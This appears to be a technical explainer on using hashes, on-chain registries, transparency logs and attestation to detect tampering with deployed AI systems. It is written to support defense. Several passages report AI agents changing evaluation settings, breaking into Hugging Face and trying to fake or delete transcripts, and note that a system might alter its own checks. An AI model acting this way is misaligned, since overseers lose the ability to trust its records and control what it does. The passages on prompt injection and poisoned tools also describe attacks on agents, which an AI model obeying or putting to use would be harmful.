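# Self-attestation and tamper detection for AI systems using on-chain code hashes

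## What do a hash, a public record and an attestation each show?

An AI system in use consists mostly of files that hold its weights, the numbers a model learned in training, and the code that runs them. Software can reduce those files to a hash, a short fixed-length fingerprint that changes if any bit of the data changes. If the developer publishes the hash on a blockchain, where nobody can quietly rewrite it, anyone who holds the files can later recompute the hash and compare the two, which will no longer match if a file has been altered. In self-attestation, the software being checked computes its own hash and reports the result. In remote attestation, a separate protected component measures the software and signs the result for a distant party.

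The ingredients are much older than today's AI systems, and each supports a narrower conclusion than the combination seems to promise.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function accepts input of nearly any size and returns output of a fixed size. A common choice is SHA-256, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) specifies in NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012). Its output is 256 bits long, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Yaga, Mell and colleagues (2018), in *Blockchain Technology Overview*, print the outputs for two inputs that differ by one character, "1" and "2":

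```
"1"  6b86b273ff34fce19d6b804eff5a3f5747ada4eaa22f1d49c01e52ddb7875b4b
"2"  d4735e3a265e16eee03f59718b9b5d03019c07d8b6c51f90da3a666eec13ab35
```

The two lines agree in three of their 64 positions, and two random strings would agree in about four. The hashes therefore don't show how different the inputs were. Correcting a typo in a system's instructions and replacing all its weights both produce an unrelated new hash.

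The check relies on two properties. Second-preimage resistance means that, given a file, nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same hash. Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find any two different files with the same hash, though such pairs must exist because there are more possible files than possible hashes. Finding a second preimage by blind trial takes on the order of 2^256 attempts, while finding a collision takes only about 2^128, because each new file can match any of the earlier ones. Yaga and colleagues calculate that the entire Bitcoin network of 2015, at 300 quadrillion hashes per second, would have needed roughly 3.6 × 10^13 years to produce a collision.

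The hash property that matters depends on who is under suspicion. An intruder swapping a file whose hash is already public has to find a second preimage. A developer who prepares two versions of a model before publishing anything, one for inspectors and one for customers, needs only a collision.

SHA-256 currently withstands both. The function mixes each block of data in 64 steps, and cryptanalysts measure their progress by attacking versions with fewer steps. *Free State Words, Claws and Lists* (Porechna, Benisek and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have produced actual collisions for up to 36 steps. It also presents an attack on 39 steps, not yet run at full scale, that would take work equivalent to about 2^98.7 computations of the shortened function. For more than a decade before this year's advances, collision attacks had not got past 31 steps. Progress has clearly sped up,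 but the full function still has what the paper calls "a substantial security margin". The hash function is probably the part of a check on an AI system that is least likely to fail.

To make a digital signature, the signer uses a private key, which they keep secret, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the private key signed exactly this data. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that browsers use signatures to check that a website is authentic. A valid signature shows which key signed the data, but not whether the data is true or whether the key was stolen. Signature schemes can also weaken as people find new attacks. The same piece describes an attack, found with Anthropic's model Claude, that significantly weakens HAWK, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers, but affects no system in production.

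Weights can run to hundreds of gigabytes, and with a single hash over the whole file, checking any part means reading all of it. A Merkle tree avoids this. Software cuts the file into pieces, hashes each piece, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash remains, the Merkle root. For four pieces with hashes h1 to h4, the root is H(H(h1, h2), H(h3, h4)). *PBL* (2023), a paper on personal blockchain ledgers, notes that a small change anywhere changes the root. This happens because each hash above the bottom level is computed from the two below it. To check the third piece, a person needs only that piece, h4, H(h1, h2) and the root. Checking one piece of a million-piece file takes about twenty hashes.

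### Public records

A hash is useful only if the reference value it is compared with is safe. If that value is stored on the same server as the file, whoever replaces the file can replace the value too.

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep copies of. New entries are added in blocks, and each block contains the hash of the previous block's header, which contains a hash of that block's data. Changing an old entry therefore changes its block's hash and breaks the link to every later block, so other participants can detect and reject the altered version. Yaga and colleagues distinguish tamper-evident records, which make alterations easy to detect, from tamper-resistant ones, which make them difficult or resource-intensive. Users can add entries but cannot overwrite them, so a correction is a new entry and the old one stays readable. For AI systems, the relevant structure is an on-chain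 registry, a program on the blockchain that stores reference values and the rules for changing them.

A transparency log offers a similar guarantee about history but is run by a single operator. The operator adds entries to a public list, builds a Merkle tree over them and periodically signs the root. Outsiders who kept an earlier root can check that the current list still contains every entry that root covered. The operator can still misbehave, but outsiders who monitor the log can detect it.

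Either kind of record can show that someone with a particular key posted a particular value by a particular time, and that the value has not changed since. Other evidence is needed to link that value to a machine in a data center, because a developer can post the hash of a model it never deploys.

### Attestation

An attestation is evidence about what software a machine is running. A verifier checks this evidence and decides whether to accept it. The evidence normally includes a measurement, which is a hash of the code, weights or settings on the machine. The verifier compares the measurement with a reference value.

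The standard vocabulary for attestation comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, distinguishes the environment that takes a measurement from the environment being measured. "Normally, Claims are not self-asserted," they write. In their example, code in a device's read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then measures the operating system's kernel. The bootloader must not be able to alter what the earlier code recorded about it.

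Such a chain must begin with a component that nothing else has measured, called the root of trust. The verifier assumes that this component behaves as intended, and every later check depends on it. Its manufacturer usually vouches for it, and in some designs it is built into the processor. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trust, a choice one party makes about a system, from trustworthiness, a quality of the system. The verifier chooses to trust the root without a measurement to support that choice.

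Self-attestation combines the two environments. The architecture permits this in some implementations, but its security requirements depend on enough isolation that the measured software cannot forge evidence about itself. A program that reports its own hash has no such isolation unless something else provides it.

A compromised machine could also resend a correct answer that it recorded before the attack. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number that the response has to incorporate. *Remote Attestation*, a literature review by Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm (2020), describes this as the common countermeasure. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the nonce shows only that the signature is recent. The machine may have taken the measurement long before signing it, for example at startup.

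### What can change, and who can change it

Besides the weights, several other parts of a deployed system shape what a user receives. The inference code loads the weights and turns a request into an answer. The system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's text, can change the model's behavior without changing the weights. Tools let the model search, run programs or send messages, so a new tool or a wider permission gives the same model new abilities. Filters block some requests and some answers. Settings control, among other things, how much randomness goes into each answer and how long the model may reason. Routing determines which machine and which model receive each request.

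A hash covers only the bytes that went into it. If a developer publishes a hash of the weights, an operator can rewrite the system prompt or switch off a filter and the weights will still match. Routing is even harder to cover because the decision may happen on another machine, so every file on the measured server can match its hash while the user's request goes to a different one.

Alterations also differ by their source, and the source largely determines what a matching hash is worth.

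Accidents such as a disk error, an interrupted copy or an old version left on one server out of a thousand are easy to detect. Nobody is trying to fool the check, so even a system that hashes its own files will usually catch them.

According to Banks and colleagues, an attacker aims to stay undetected during an attestation while keeping a presence on the device. A public reference value helps against an outside intruder, who cannot rewrite it along with the file. But an intruder who controls the software that computes the hash can also control what hash it reports, so a component that the intruder cannot control must compute the hash.

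An insider who can approve releases may not need to defeat the measurement, because they can have the hash of an altered version registered as the new reference value. The hashes will then match. Protection against this depends on how many people must agree to change the reference value and whether anyone reviews the change.

The developer, which builds the system, and the operator, which runs it, are often the same company. That company may choose which hash to publish, which files to run and which software compares them. It also has physical access to the machines, a case that much of the attestation literature excludes by assumption. Banks and colleagues list five kinds of attacker, three of which have physical access, and report that protocols typically disregard those three because defending against them at the protocol level is infeasible. This is a poor fit for an AI company that runs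 its model in its own data center and is itself under suspicion, though it may be reasonable for a factory sensor under attack over the internet.

The last source of tampering is the AI system itself. OpenAI has said that in July 2026 some of its agents ran commands on the company's research computers and changed evaluation settings. In this case the developer wants the check to work, and can keep the measuring software and the signing keys away from the model. The danger is that a system may have enough access to alter both its own files and the component that measures them.

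Whether the check works depends on the threat. Matching hashes can be quite good evidence that a faulty disk hasn't corrupted the code, but nearly worthless as evidence that a company hasn't changed the code if that company controls both hashes.

### Three claims that sound alike

When people say a system has been "verified", they may mean that a file is unchanged, that the system is running that file, or that the running system behaves acceptably.

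A hash and a public record can support the claim that a file is unchanged. If someone honestly computes the hash of a weights file and it matches the recorded value, the file is almost certainly the one the developer registered. This is true even if no machine has ever loaded the file.

A claim about what code is running needs attestation. Banks and colleagues describe attacks in which a device presents a correct copy of its code for inspection and executes different code. The hash matches, but it is the hash of the copy rather than of the code being executed. To rule this out, a verifier needs reason to believe that the measured bytes are the ones the processor uses, and will remain so after the measurement. Birkholz and colleagues concede that the machine's state might change immediately after it produces the evidence, so a verifier can only decide how old the evidence may be.

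A hash alone cannot support the claim about behavior. Birkholz and colleagues write of verifying that a system is in a good state "for some value of 'good'", and in practice a good state is whatever the verifier's policy accepts. A model registered with a dangerous flaw will keep matching its reference value, and a repair that makes the system safer will produce a mismatch.

Evidence about a model's behavior has to come from testing, but a hash can help link test results to a deployed system. If evaluators publish their results with the model's hash, and an attestation later shows that a server is running software with the same hash, the results apply to that server, within the limits of what was tested. The inference is weaker if the hash leaves out things that affect behavior, such as the system prompt and tools. Testing the weights under one system prompt with no tools provides much less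 evidence about how the same weights will behave under another prompt with access to email and a bank account.

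## How would an AI system check its own code against an on-chain record?

For each release, the developer prepares a reference hash. The system then hashes its own files, fetches the reference hash, compares the two and acts on the result. Working software exists for every step, but no AI system in public service appears to run the whole check on itself.

```
Developer, once per release
    manifest  = path and hash of every covered file, in a fixed order
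                (for the weights: the Merkle root over 4 KB blocks)
    reference = SHA-256(manifest)
    add reference to the on-chain registry     # several people must sign

System, at start-up
    measured = SHA-256(manifest on disk)
    approved = hashes now in the registry
    if the registry cannot be read:    limit the system and retry
    if measured is not in approved:    halt and raise an alarm
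    hash each small file and compare it with the manifest
    load the weights, checking every block against the Merkle root

System, while running
    every few minutes:    read the registry again
                          if measured is no longer approved, limit the system
```

Each line involves a design choice, and some of the choices matter more than the hashing.

### Fixing the package

A manifest is a file that lists everything the check covers, with a hash for each item. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that lists the hash of every file in a model, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads. One signature covers the whole list. A deployed system needs a longer list that also includes the inference code, system prompt, tools,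 filters and settings.

The same content must also produce the same bytes every time. If two tools write the same fields in a different order, their hashes will differ even though nobody has altered the system. Software from Phala, a company that hosts applications, prevents this by sorting the manifest's fields alphabetically and writing them in one fixed format before hashing, according to Phala's *Understanding Onchain KMS*. Even a change to the setting that makes logs public needs a newly approved hash. Everyone has to use the same hash function too. Phala names SHA-256 on that page, but its guide to shared approval of updates describes the same value as a keccak256 hash. A person who recomputed it with the wrong function would get a mismatch on untouched files.

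Some gaps in a manifest are easy to miss. Phala's manifest lists the names of the environment variables (settings the operator passes in at launch) that a program may read, but not their values. If a system received its prompt that way, changing the prompt would not change the hash. A manifest can also refer to a container image (a package holding a program and everything it needs to run) by a tag such as "latest", which whoever controls the image library can later attach to a different image. NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running AI agents, refers to the image by its hash instead, and NVIDIA says an automated test blocks any code change that goes back to a movable tag.

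The hash has to exclude files that change as the agent works, such as its memory, logs and working documents, or it would stop matching the on-chain record almost immediately. This leaves a gap in the check, since an agent's memory can affect its behavior as much as its prompt does.

### Publishing the reference value and changing it

The simplest place to store the reference value is a file next to the software. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) presents a tool that does this for the instruction files of coding agents. The tool recomputes each file's hash at installation and aborts on a mismatch. It also keeps a local list of what it installed, stamped with a key stored on the same machine. The stamp catches accidental edits, but a hostile program running under the same user account can read the key and forge a valid stamp. That program can't alter a reference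 value stored in an on-chain registry.

Phala uses a small contract for each application, which stores the approved manifest hashes, the approved machines and the address of an owner who can change both lists. Because the contract can hold several hashes, an operator can move servers to a new release one at a time while both versions pass. But a version with a known flaw also keeps passing until the owner removes its hash, so registering an update should normally include setting a date to remove the old hash.

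By default the owner is a single key, and whoever holds it can approve any code at all. Phala recommends handing ownership of important applications to a multi-signature wallet, a contract that acts only when enough of its members have signed, for example three out of five. An update then takes three stages:

1. The operator submits the new manifest and receives its hash. Nothing changes on the running machine.
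2. The signers approve a transaction that adds the hash to the contract.
3. Phala's software confirms that the hash is on the blockchain and restarts the application on the new version.

The old version keeps serving users until the restart, so an abandoned update needs no repair. However, Phala estimates that fixing a broken release takes minutes to hours instead of seconds. A team can also put a timelock in front of the registry, which forces a delay between proposing a hash and approving it. Outsiders could inspect the change during that delay, but an urgent safety fix would have to wait just as long unless the team has a faster route for emergencies, which would also need guarding.

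The signers see only a string of 64 characters. The signing tool does not check that the string corresponds to anything, so Phala tells signers to compare it with the release it supposedly came from. Phala warns in its guide, "A mistyped hash means you authorized the wrong code to run." Five signatures therefore add little assurance if four of the signers copy the value from the first. Ideally, each signer would build the package from source and compute the hash independently, which works only if the build produces identical bytes on different machines.

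A system that keeps learning needs to update its on-chain record every time its weights change. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) demonstrates such an update on a test version of the Solana blockchain, where an agent's weights change only through a transaction that the holder of its key authorizes. Anyone with access to the test ledger could check the authorization for as long as the network retained the data. The paper notes that the transaction does not prove what experience led to the change. It demonstrates only a single sequence of steps, so it gives little idea of how well this would work for a large model that changed often.

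### Measuring 140 GB of weights

Hashing the small files takes moments, but the weights need more thought. Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves AI models, uses a 140 GB model cut into 4 KB blocks to explain its own packaging of weights. The sizes of a binary Merkle tree over those blocks follow directly:

```
blocks:            140,000,000,000 / 4,096  ≈  34.2 million
levels:            2^25 ≈ 33.6 million,  2^26 ≈ 67.1 million   →   26 levels
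to check a block:  26 hashes × 32 bytes     =  832 bytes
```

If the machine can read and hash 2 GB per second, hashing the whole file takes about 70 seconds, which is tolerable once at start-up. With a single hash over the file, the machine would have to repeat that full pass to check even one block. The tree lets it check a 4 KB block using only that block and 26 stored hashes. This takes a few millionths of a second, which is fast enough to do every time a program reads from the disk.

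The tree also removes the need for a separate pass at start-up. Once the manifest's hash matches an approved value, the system can rely on the Merkle root inside the manifest and check each block as it loads. This catches a change that a single early check would miss, where somebody replaces the file after the check but before the program reads it.

Linux already has a component that works this way, called dm-verity. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page, the kernel follows the hashes up to the root whenever a program asks for data, and by default the read fails if they do not match. The program needs no changes. The kernel uses a wider tree than the binary one, with 128 hashes in each 4 KB node, so four levels are enough for 140 GB. Each hash is 1/128 the size of the block it covers, so the whole tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the data, which matches Tinfoil's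 measurement. In Tinfoil's tests on a fast drive, loading a model took about 80% longer with the checks on. An optional setting saves work by checking each block only the first time it is read, but according to the documentation, it detects only changes made while the disk was offline.

Checking every read doesn't detect changes made after loading, because the server then answers requests from a copy of the weights in the memory of its AI chips, without involving dm-verity. The system can keep checking the disk, and a full pass every hour would keep the drive busy about 2% of the time. Random samples require less reading. If somebody has altered a fraction f of the blocks, k random checks all miss the alteration with probability (1 − f)^k. With 1% of the blocks altered, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, and they read only 1.2 MB. Retraining tends to change weights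 throughout the file, so a few samples would probably reveal it. If only one block has changed, the same 300 checks find it about once in 114,000 attempts.

But all of these checks examine the copy on disk, while the copy in memory produces the answers. Restarting the server periodically forces a fresh copy to be loaded and checked, which limits how long an altered copy can stay in memory. Restarts cause downtime, so the operator has to decide how often to do them.

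### Fetching the record

A blockchain makes the published hash hard to rewrite, but the system still has to read the hash from the blockchain. Most software does this by asking a company's server. a16z crypto's *Building Helios* points out that users have to trust these companies because they cannot verify the answers.

An attack in April 2026 exploited that trust. LayerZero, whose protocol carries messages between blockchains, runs a service that confirms events on one chain so that a contract on another can act on them. Attackers compromised servers that the service used to read the blockchain. The altered servers returned correct data to LayerZero's monitoring tools but false data to the confirming service. The attackers also flooded an outside provider with traffic, which left the service relying on two compromised servers. The service then signed a confirmation of a forged message, and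 KelpDAO, an application whose contract required only that one confirmation, lost about $292 million.

The attackers didn't need to change any blockchain. An AI system that fetched its approved hash from a single server would be vulnerable in the same way, and an outside check might miss the problem because the server could send the correct hash to the outside checker. Querying several independent providers helps, provided the system doesn't silently rely on the remaining ones when others go down.

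A system can go further by running a light client, a small program that follows the blockchain's block headers and checks the signatures on them. The client accepts a stored value only when a chain of hashes connects that value to a header, so the provider can refuse to answer but cannot easily give a false answer. Helios, a light client for Ethereum, has to start from a checkpoint, which is the hash of a block that the user already accepts. According to its documentation, checkpoints are the root of trust, a malicious one can lead the client to the wrong chain, and the software is experimental. The checkpoint therefore needs as much protection as the reference value would have needed, although it is the same for every user of the blockchain and people can compare it with many public sources.

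An old answer can be as harmful as a false one. If the developer withdrew a version yesterday, an accurate record from last week still lists it as approved. The system should therefore note which block an answer came from and reject the answer if that block is more than a few minutes old.

### Comparing and responding

The comparison is simple, but in a strict self-check the system's own program makes it, so an intruder who controls the program also controls the result. Phala has a separate key service make the comparison. The application runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor feature that isolates a program from the machine's owner and can sign measurements of it. When the application starts, the key service checks the signed measurement and reads the contract. It releases the application's cryptographic keys only if both the manifest hash and the machine are on the approved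 lists. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025), a review of parts of the open-source software behind this service, describes the machine recording the manifest hash before it generates or receives those keys. The auditors recommended a further audit of the key service, which their review had not fully covered.

In *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of AI agents, a contract on the blockchain compares the hash of the running service with its registered hash before assigning it a task. By default, the contract allows two seconds for the answer. Because the running service's hash is computed outside the blockchain, the contract can reliably compare the two hashes but cannot verify that the first is correct.

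When the hashes differ, the operator has three basic options: stop the system, log the mismatch and continue, or restrict what the system can do. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Runtime Uses Digest-Verified Blueprints for Tamper-Proof Agent Configurations?* explains that a NemoClaw launch fails if the hash of the agent's configuration package does not match. dm-verity has a setting that logs a bad block but still delivers the data, which may help with diagnosis but leaves users with the altered version. Under Phala's approach, the altered application may start, but without keys it can't read its stored secrets or prove its identity to others.

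The best response to a mismatch probably depends on how many machines are affected and what they can do. If one server in a thousand has a mismatch, a disk error is the likely cause, and shutting that server down causes little disruption. If all thousand differ at once, somebody may have released an update before registering it, and shutting them all down would cut off every user because of a clerical mistake. Taking away the system's ability to spend money, send messages or run code would contain most of the danger while people investigate.

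The system also needs a rule for when it can't reach the registry. If it halts whenever the connection fails, anyone who can block the connection can shut it down, but if it keeps running normally, that person can keep an altered version in use indefinitely. A grace period is a reasonable compromise: the system continues for, say, an hour after its last successful check and then loses its more dangerous permissions. NEAR, a blockchain organization, built a similar limit into its Shade Agents, which are programs that hold assets and sign transactions. The limit takes effect even if no one notices a problem. NEAR's *Agent Contract* explains that each agent's registration lasts for a set period, and NEAR's *Terminology* adds that an agent whose registration has expired can't use the contract's protected functions.

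### A test of checking before each request

Few published experiments measure what this kind of check stops. Nguyen and Husain (2026) describe one in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*. Their check compares an agent's setup with approved values before the agent's model runs, though it doesn't use a blockchain. In the experiment, agents from a group of organizations send each other requests. A program outside the model checks who is asking, whether a recognized organization vouches for them, whether the agent has its approved setup and whether each action is allowed.

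The setup check compares the running model with the approved one, a web-search tool with the approved tool, and a SHA-256 hash of the system prompt with the recorded hash. Only the prompt check uses a hash. The tool check compares module and function names, so it would presumably miss an edit that kept both names. Two of the models in the tests, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are commercial products whose weights customers cannot read. For these, the model check can establish only which model the agent is set to call.

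Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organizations, each with five agents handling university work such as admissions and financial aid. For the security tests, they used two of the organizations and 14 kinds of attack. They ran each attack in five wordings on five models, three times each, for 75 trials per attack. They added the defenses one at a time. A panel of five AI models judged whether each attack had been stopped. Four of the five judges were also among the models being tested, so they sometimes evaluated their own results, although the judges agreed on 96% of votes.

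The setup check was aimed at three of the attacks:

| Attack | Stopped without the setup check | Stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone substitutes a different model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone replaces a tool with a poisoned version | 81% | 100% |
| Someone alters the system prompt | 27% | 100% |

The left-hand column is more informative. A model sometimes refused to follow a poisoned tool or an altered prompt because the result looked harmful, but the substituted model did its job, so its behavior did not reveal the swap. The perfect scores on the right are less surprising, since the researchers changed exactly the values that the check compares, and a comparison in ordinary code does not depend on how a request is worded.

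With all the blocking defenses on, the share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 84%, though some of the underlying figures are inferred from how the checks work. For the 11 attacks the researchers measured at every stage, the share rose from 40% to 80%. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often as before, 92% of the time against 91%, and the checks added about 174 millionths of a second to a request. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, succeeded about half the time with or without the defenses. An agent with exactly its approved model, tools and prompt can still follow a malicious instruction in a document.

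Nguyen and Husain write of their check, "We do not measure binaries, containers, or the host." In the simulation, the check runs once, when a request first enters the group, and does not run again when the request reaches other agents. It also runs in the same process as the agent and relies on what the host machine reports. They conclude that it can detect changes by ordinary software but can't guarantee anything against someone who controls the host. The experiment is therefore good evidence that comparing configurations catches substitutions that the models themselves miss, but it provides no evidence about an operator who wants to deceive the verifier.

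### What is in service today

No public example of a full on-chain self-check has come to light, though a company could be running one privately. In the closest live systems, something other than the application checks the code against the record. Phala's key service does this for any application it hosts, which can include an AI agent. EigenCloud, another hosting service, records the hash of each deployment's container image on a blockchain and gives keys only to the verified image. Lit Protocol, which manages cryptographic keys and is not an AI system, uses the same kind of contract as Phala, controlled by a multi-signature wallet. Anyone can read the history of every hash the wallet's signers have added or removed. NemoClaw checks AI agents at each launch, but against a file that comes with the software.

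NEAR's Shade Agents came closest to the original idea. NEAR's *Shade Agents* describes a contract that stores the expected hash of the agent's code and an agent that submits evidence of what it is running. The processor measures the code and the contract compares the measurement with the stored hash, so even here the agent only delivers the evidence. NEAR's *Shade Agents (deprecated)* announced that active maintenance of the framework would end after April 19, 2026.

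Many AI agents have entries on a blockchain, but the entries mostly establish that an agent has a name and an owner. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 agents registered under ERC-8004, a standard that provides separate registries for identity, reputation and validation. The registrations all took place within eight hours on January 29, 2026. About ten weeks later, 7,856 of the agents had no link to a description, and Liu could retrieve a readable description for only 72. The validation registry, which is meant for stronger checks on agents' work, was not yet in meaningful use.

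## What does a blockchain add to the check?

Where the reference hash is stored determines who could change it and whether anyone else would find out. It doesn't affect how the two hashes are compared.

| Location | Who can change the value | Who would notice | Can readers see different values? | Does it prove a date? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the program | Anyone who can alter the program | Someone with an older copy | Yes | No | None |
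| Developer's website | The developer, or an intruder on the site | Someone who saved the old page | Yes | No | Almost none |
| Transparency log | The signer can add a value but not quietly remove one | People monitoring the log | Yes, unless readers or witnesses compare notes | Yes, if the timestamp is honest | Often free to the signer |
| Blockchain | Whoever the contract's rules allow; old values stay readable | Anyone following the contract | No, if they verify the chain themselves | Yes, a latest possible date | A fee per entry, often under ten cents |

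A program can't contain a hash of its entire file, because writing the hash into the file changes the file. The developer has to leave the field that holds the hash out of the calculation. Anyone who alters the code can then compute a new hash and write it into that field, so the check catches little besides disk errors.

A website at least separates the value from the program, so an intruder has to break into both. But the developer can replace the value at any time without leaving a trace. The server can also send one value to an inspector and another to everyone else.

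### Showing everyone the same record

A transparency log can have that second problem too. Suppose the operator of a log, or someone who has broken into it, keeps two versions of the list, one with the hash of model A for the regulator and one with the hash of model B for customers. Each list has its own Merkle tree and a properly signed root. Both groups can confirm that their hash is in the list and that the list has only grown, but neither check reveals the other list. Showing different records to different readers is called equivocation, or a split-view attack.

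Readers can expose a split view by comparing the roots they received, since two conflicting roots signed by the operator prove misconduct. *Fortress* (2026) explains that existing systems do this through a trusted bulletin board or gossip, where participants exchange roots outside the log. This guarantees only that honest participants will detect a split view eventually. An AI system that checks its hash at startup could accept a false record long before then. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), a formal analysis of the logs that record website certificates, found that a monitor can detect a split view if readers send it the roots they receive. However, a dishonest log could still hide an entry from the monitor while showing it to a reader.

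Witnesses make the comparison before the reader relies on the record. A witness is an independent server that stores the last root it signed for a log. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, a witness signs a new root only after checking that the new list extends the old one. The reader accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

The number of signatures a reader should require depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest or offline. If there are M witnesses and the reader requires N signatures, two conflicting roots need 2N signatures between them, so at least 2N − M witnesses must have signed both, which an honest witness never does. With 15 witnesses and a requirement of ten, a split view needs at least five dishonest witnesses. With a requirement of seven it needs none, because the log's operator can show one list to seven witnesses and the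 other list to seven different ones. But a higher requirement also makes it more likely that offline witnesses will block new entries. If six of the 15 are offline, readers who need ten signatures can't accept any new entry.

The witnesses also have to be independent. transparency.dev reported 15 dedicated witness devices in the hands of trusted custodians, but one team at Google, TrustFabric, was responsible for the whole network. In 2026 transparency.dev listed test witnesses run by that team and said that its production witness was still in preparation. Software flaws can also undermine independence. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-49834*, a notice from Croatia's national cybersecurity team, describes one in a library for checking signatures. The library let users require confirmation from several logs but did not check that the confirmations came from different logs, so one compromised log could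 satisfy the rule. The library's developers have fixed the flaw.

Blockchains use similar arithmetic but count money instead of witnesses. On Ethereum, computers called validators each put up a deposit and vote on blocks. A block becomes final when validators with two thirds of the total deposits have voted for it. For two conflicting blocks to become final, validators with at least a third of the deposits would have to vote for both, and the protocol can destroy the deposits of those that do. An attacker would have to control a great deal of money, whereas a small witness network might fail if a few organizations cooperated or a government ordered them to.

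The two approaches can also work together. Zhou (2024), in *Witnessing Sigstore's transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain*, built a contract that accepts a new root from a log only if it comes with the operator's signature and a proof that the new list extends the old one. The contract runs on Scroll, a cheaper network that periodically records its own state on Ethereum. A reader can follow the hashes from a log entry up to Ethereum and confirm that everyone else sees the same entry. The log stores most of the data, since the blockchain holds only the roots.

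All of this protects only readers who verify the blockchain themselves. A company's server, like a website, can give different readers different answers, and the compromised servers in the LayerZero attack did so.

### What anchoring proves

Anchoring means placing the hash of a file in an outside record so that people can check the file against it later. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes anchoring as a flight recorder for AI agents. Software captures selected events, such as a message between agents or a human approval, converts each to a standard format, hashes it and anchors the hash. The original stays in private storage. After an incident, an auditor hashes the stored copy again and compares the result with the anchored hash.

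A match shows that the file existed in exactly that form by the time of anchoring. Brömme counts that time from when the entry is verifiably in the record and, if the system has a finality stage, final. This gives the latest possible date for the file's creation. If a developer anchors the hash of some weights on March 1, the weights existed by then, but they could have been finished the previous summer. The developer may also have had several other models at the time, anchored or not.

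The order of entries on the blockchain can also be misleading, because it may depend on fees and network delays when several agents anchor events at once. Brömme therefore recommends giving each event a sequence number and the hash of the event before it. A developer could similarly include the hash of the previous manifest in each new release's manifest, which would make a missing release easy to spot.

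Anchoring does not show who made the file, whether anyone authorized it, or whether its contents are true or correct. Someone who takes over the recording software can discard the real message and anchor a harmless substitute, which will match its hash. Like any published hash, an anchored one doesn't show that a model is safe or that it is running anywhere. Showing that a model is running requires evidence from hardware, and systems such as Flashtestations make that evidence available to contracts on a blockchain.

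This limited proof would still be valuable in some cases. Brömme was responding to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and documented attempts to fake, edit or delete transcripts. Anchoring could have made it harder to rewrite messages that had already been captured, but it wouldn't have prevented any of this. It also can't recover events that nobody recorded or files that are later lost. The proposal hasn't been tested for performance or security, so it is unclear how well it would handle 70,000 messages.

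### Rules for changing the value, and the key that overrides them

A public log such as Sigstore's accepts any properly signed entry. If three of five people must approve each release, the software that reads the log has to enforce that rule, and different readers may enforce it differently. A blockchain can enforce it where the value is stored, because every computer that validates the blockchain runs the contract's code and rejects a change that breaks the rules. Phala's approval contracts, which *Dstack* (2025) describes, work this way. A registry with a waiting period might have four functions:

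```
propose(hash)     needs 3 of 5 signatures; records the time
accept(hash)      fails until 48 hours after the proposal
cancel(hash)      needs 1 of 5 signatures
upgrade(code)     needs the upgrade key; replaces all the rules above
```

Somebody who steals three of the signing keys can propose a hash, but the other two signers have 48 hours to notice and cancel it. The conditions can also include evidence. *Resource-Optimized and Energy-Aware Agentic AI Framework Anchored on Blockchain* (Syed and Khan, 2026) proposes a system in which AI agents inspect each stage of a software build and sign a report, and a contract allows or blocks the release based on those reports. The contract can verify the signatures but can't detect whether an agent overlooked something. The design also uses a permissioned blockchain, which only approved members can join. If the developer controls most of the members,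 the blockchain isn't much of an outside check.

The fourth function in the sketch can cancel the protection of the other three. A contract's code is normally permanent, so bugs in it can't be fixed directly. Many developers therefore split a contract into a proxy, which has a fixed address and holds the data, and a second part that contains the rules. The proxy stores the address of the second part, and changing that address replaces all the rules. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (2025) notes that whoever gains control of the proxy's administrator key can point the proxy at any code they like. At PAID Network, an attacker who had compromised this key changed the rules and could then create and destroy the project's tokens at will.

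Anyone with the upgrade key to a hash registry could immediately install rules that accept any hash. The registry's address would stay the same, and software that read only the current list of hashes would not detect the change. The blockchain would record the replacement, but only people who knew to look for it would find it.

A lack of past upgrades is weak evidence that a registry contract is safe. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (2025) cites data on 1,660 proxy contracts, of which 1,523 (91.7%) had never been upgraded, though someone presumably still could upgrade most of them. Before relying on a registry's waiting period, a verifier should find out who can upgrade the contract and how quickly. The upgrade function needs at least as many signatures and at least as long a delay as the function that accepts hashes. The developer could also give up the ability to upgrade, but then any bug in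 the registry would be permanent.

### Signing a model without a blockchain

The main alternative is Sigstore, an open-source project whose tools sign software and record the signatures in a public transparency log called Rekor. The developer logs in with an ordinary account, such as one on GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links the account to a temporary signing key. The tool signs the model's manifest with this key, so the developer has no long-term key to protect.

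To verify the model, a user specifies which account should have signed it. The software recomputes the hashes and checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this on a small language model from IBM. Verification succeeded on the original files and failed after a configuration file was deleted. Because one signature covers the whole manifest, users also can't combine files from different releases, as they could if each file had its own signature.

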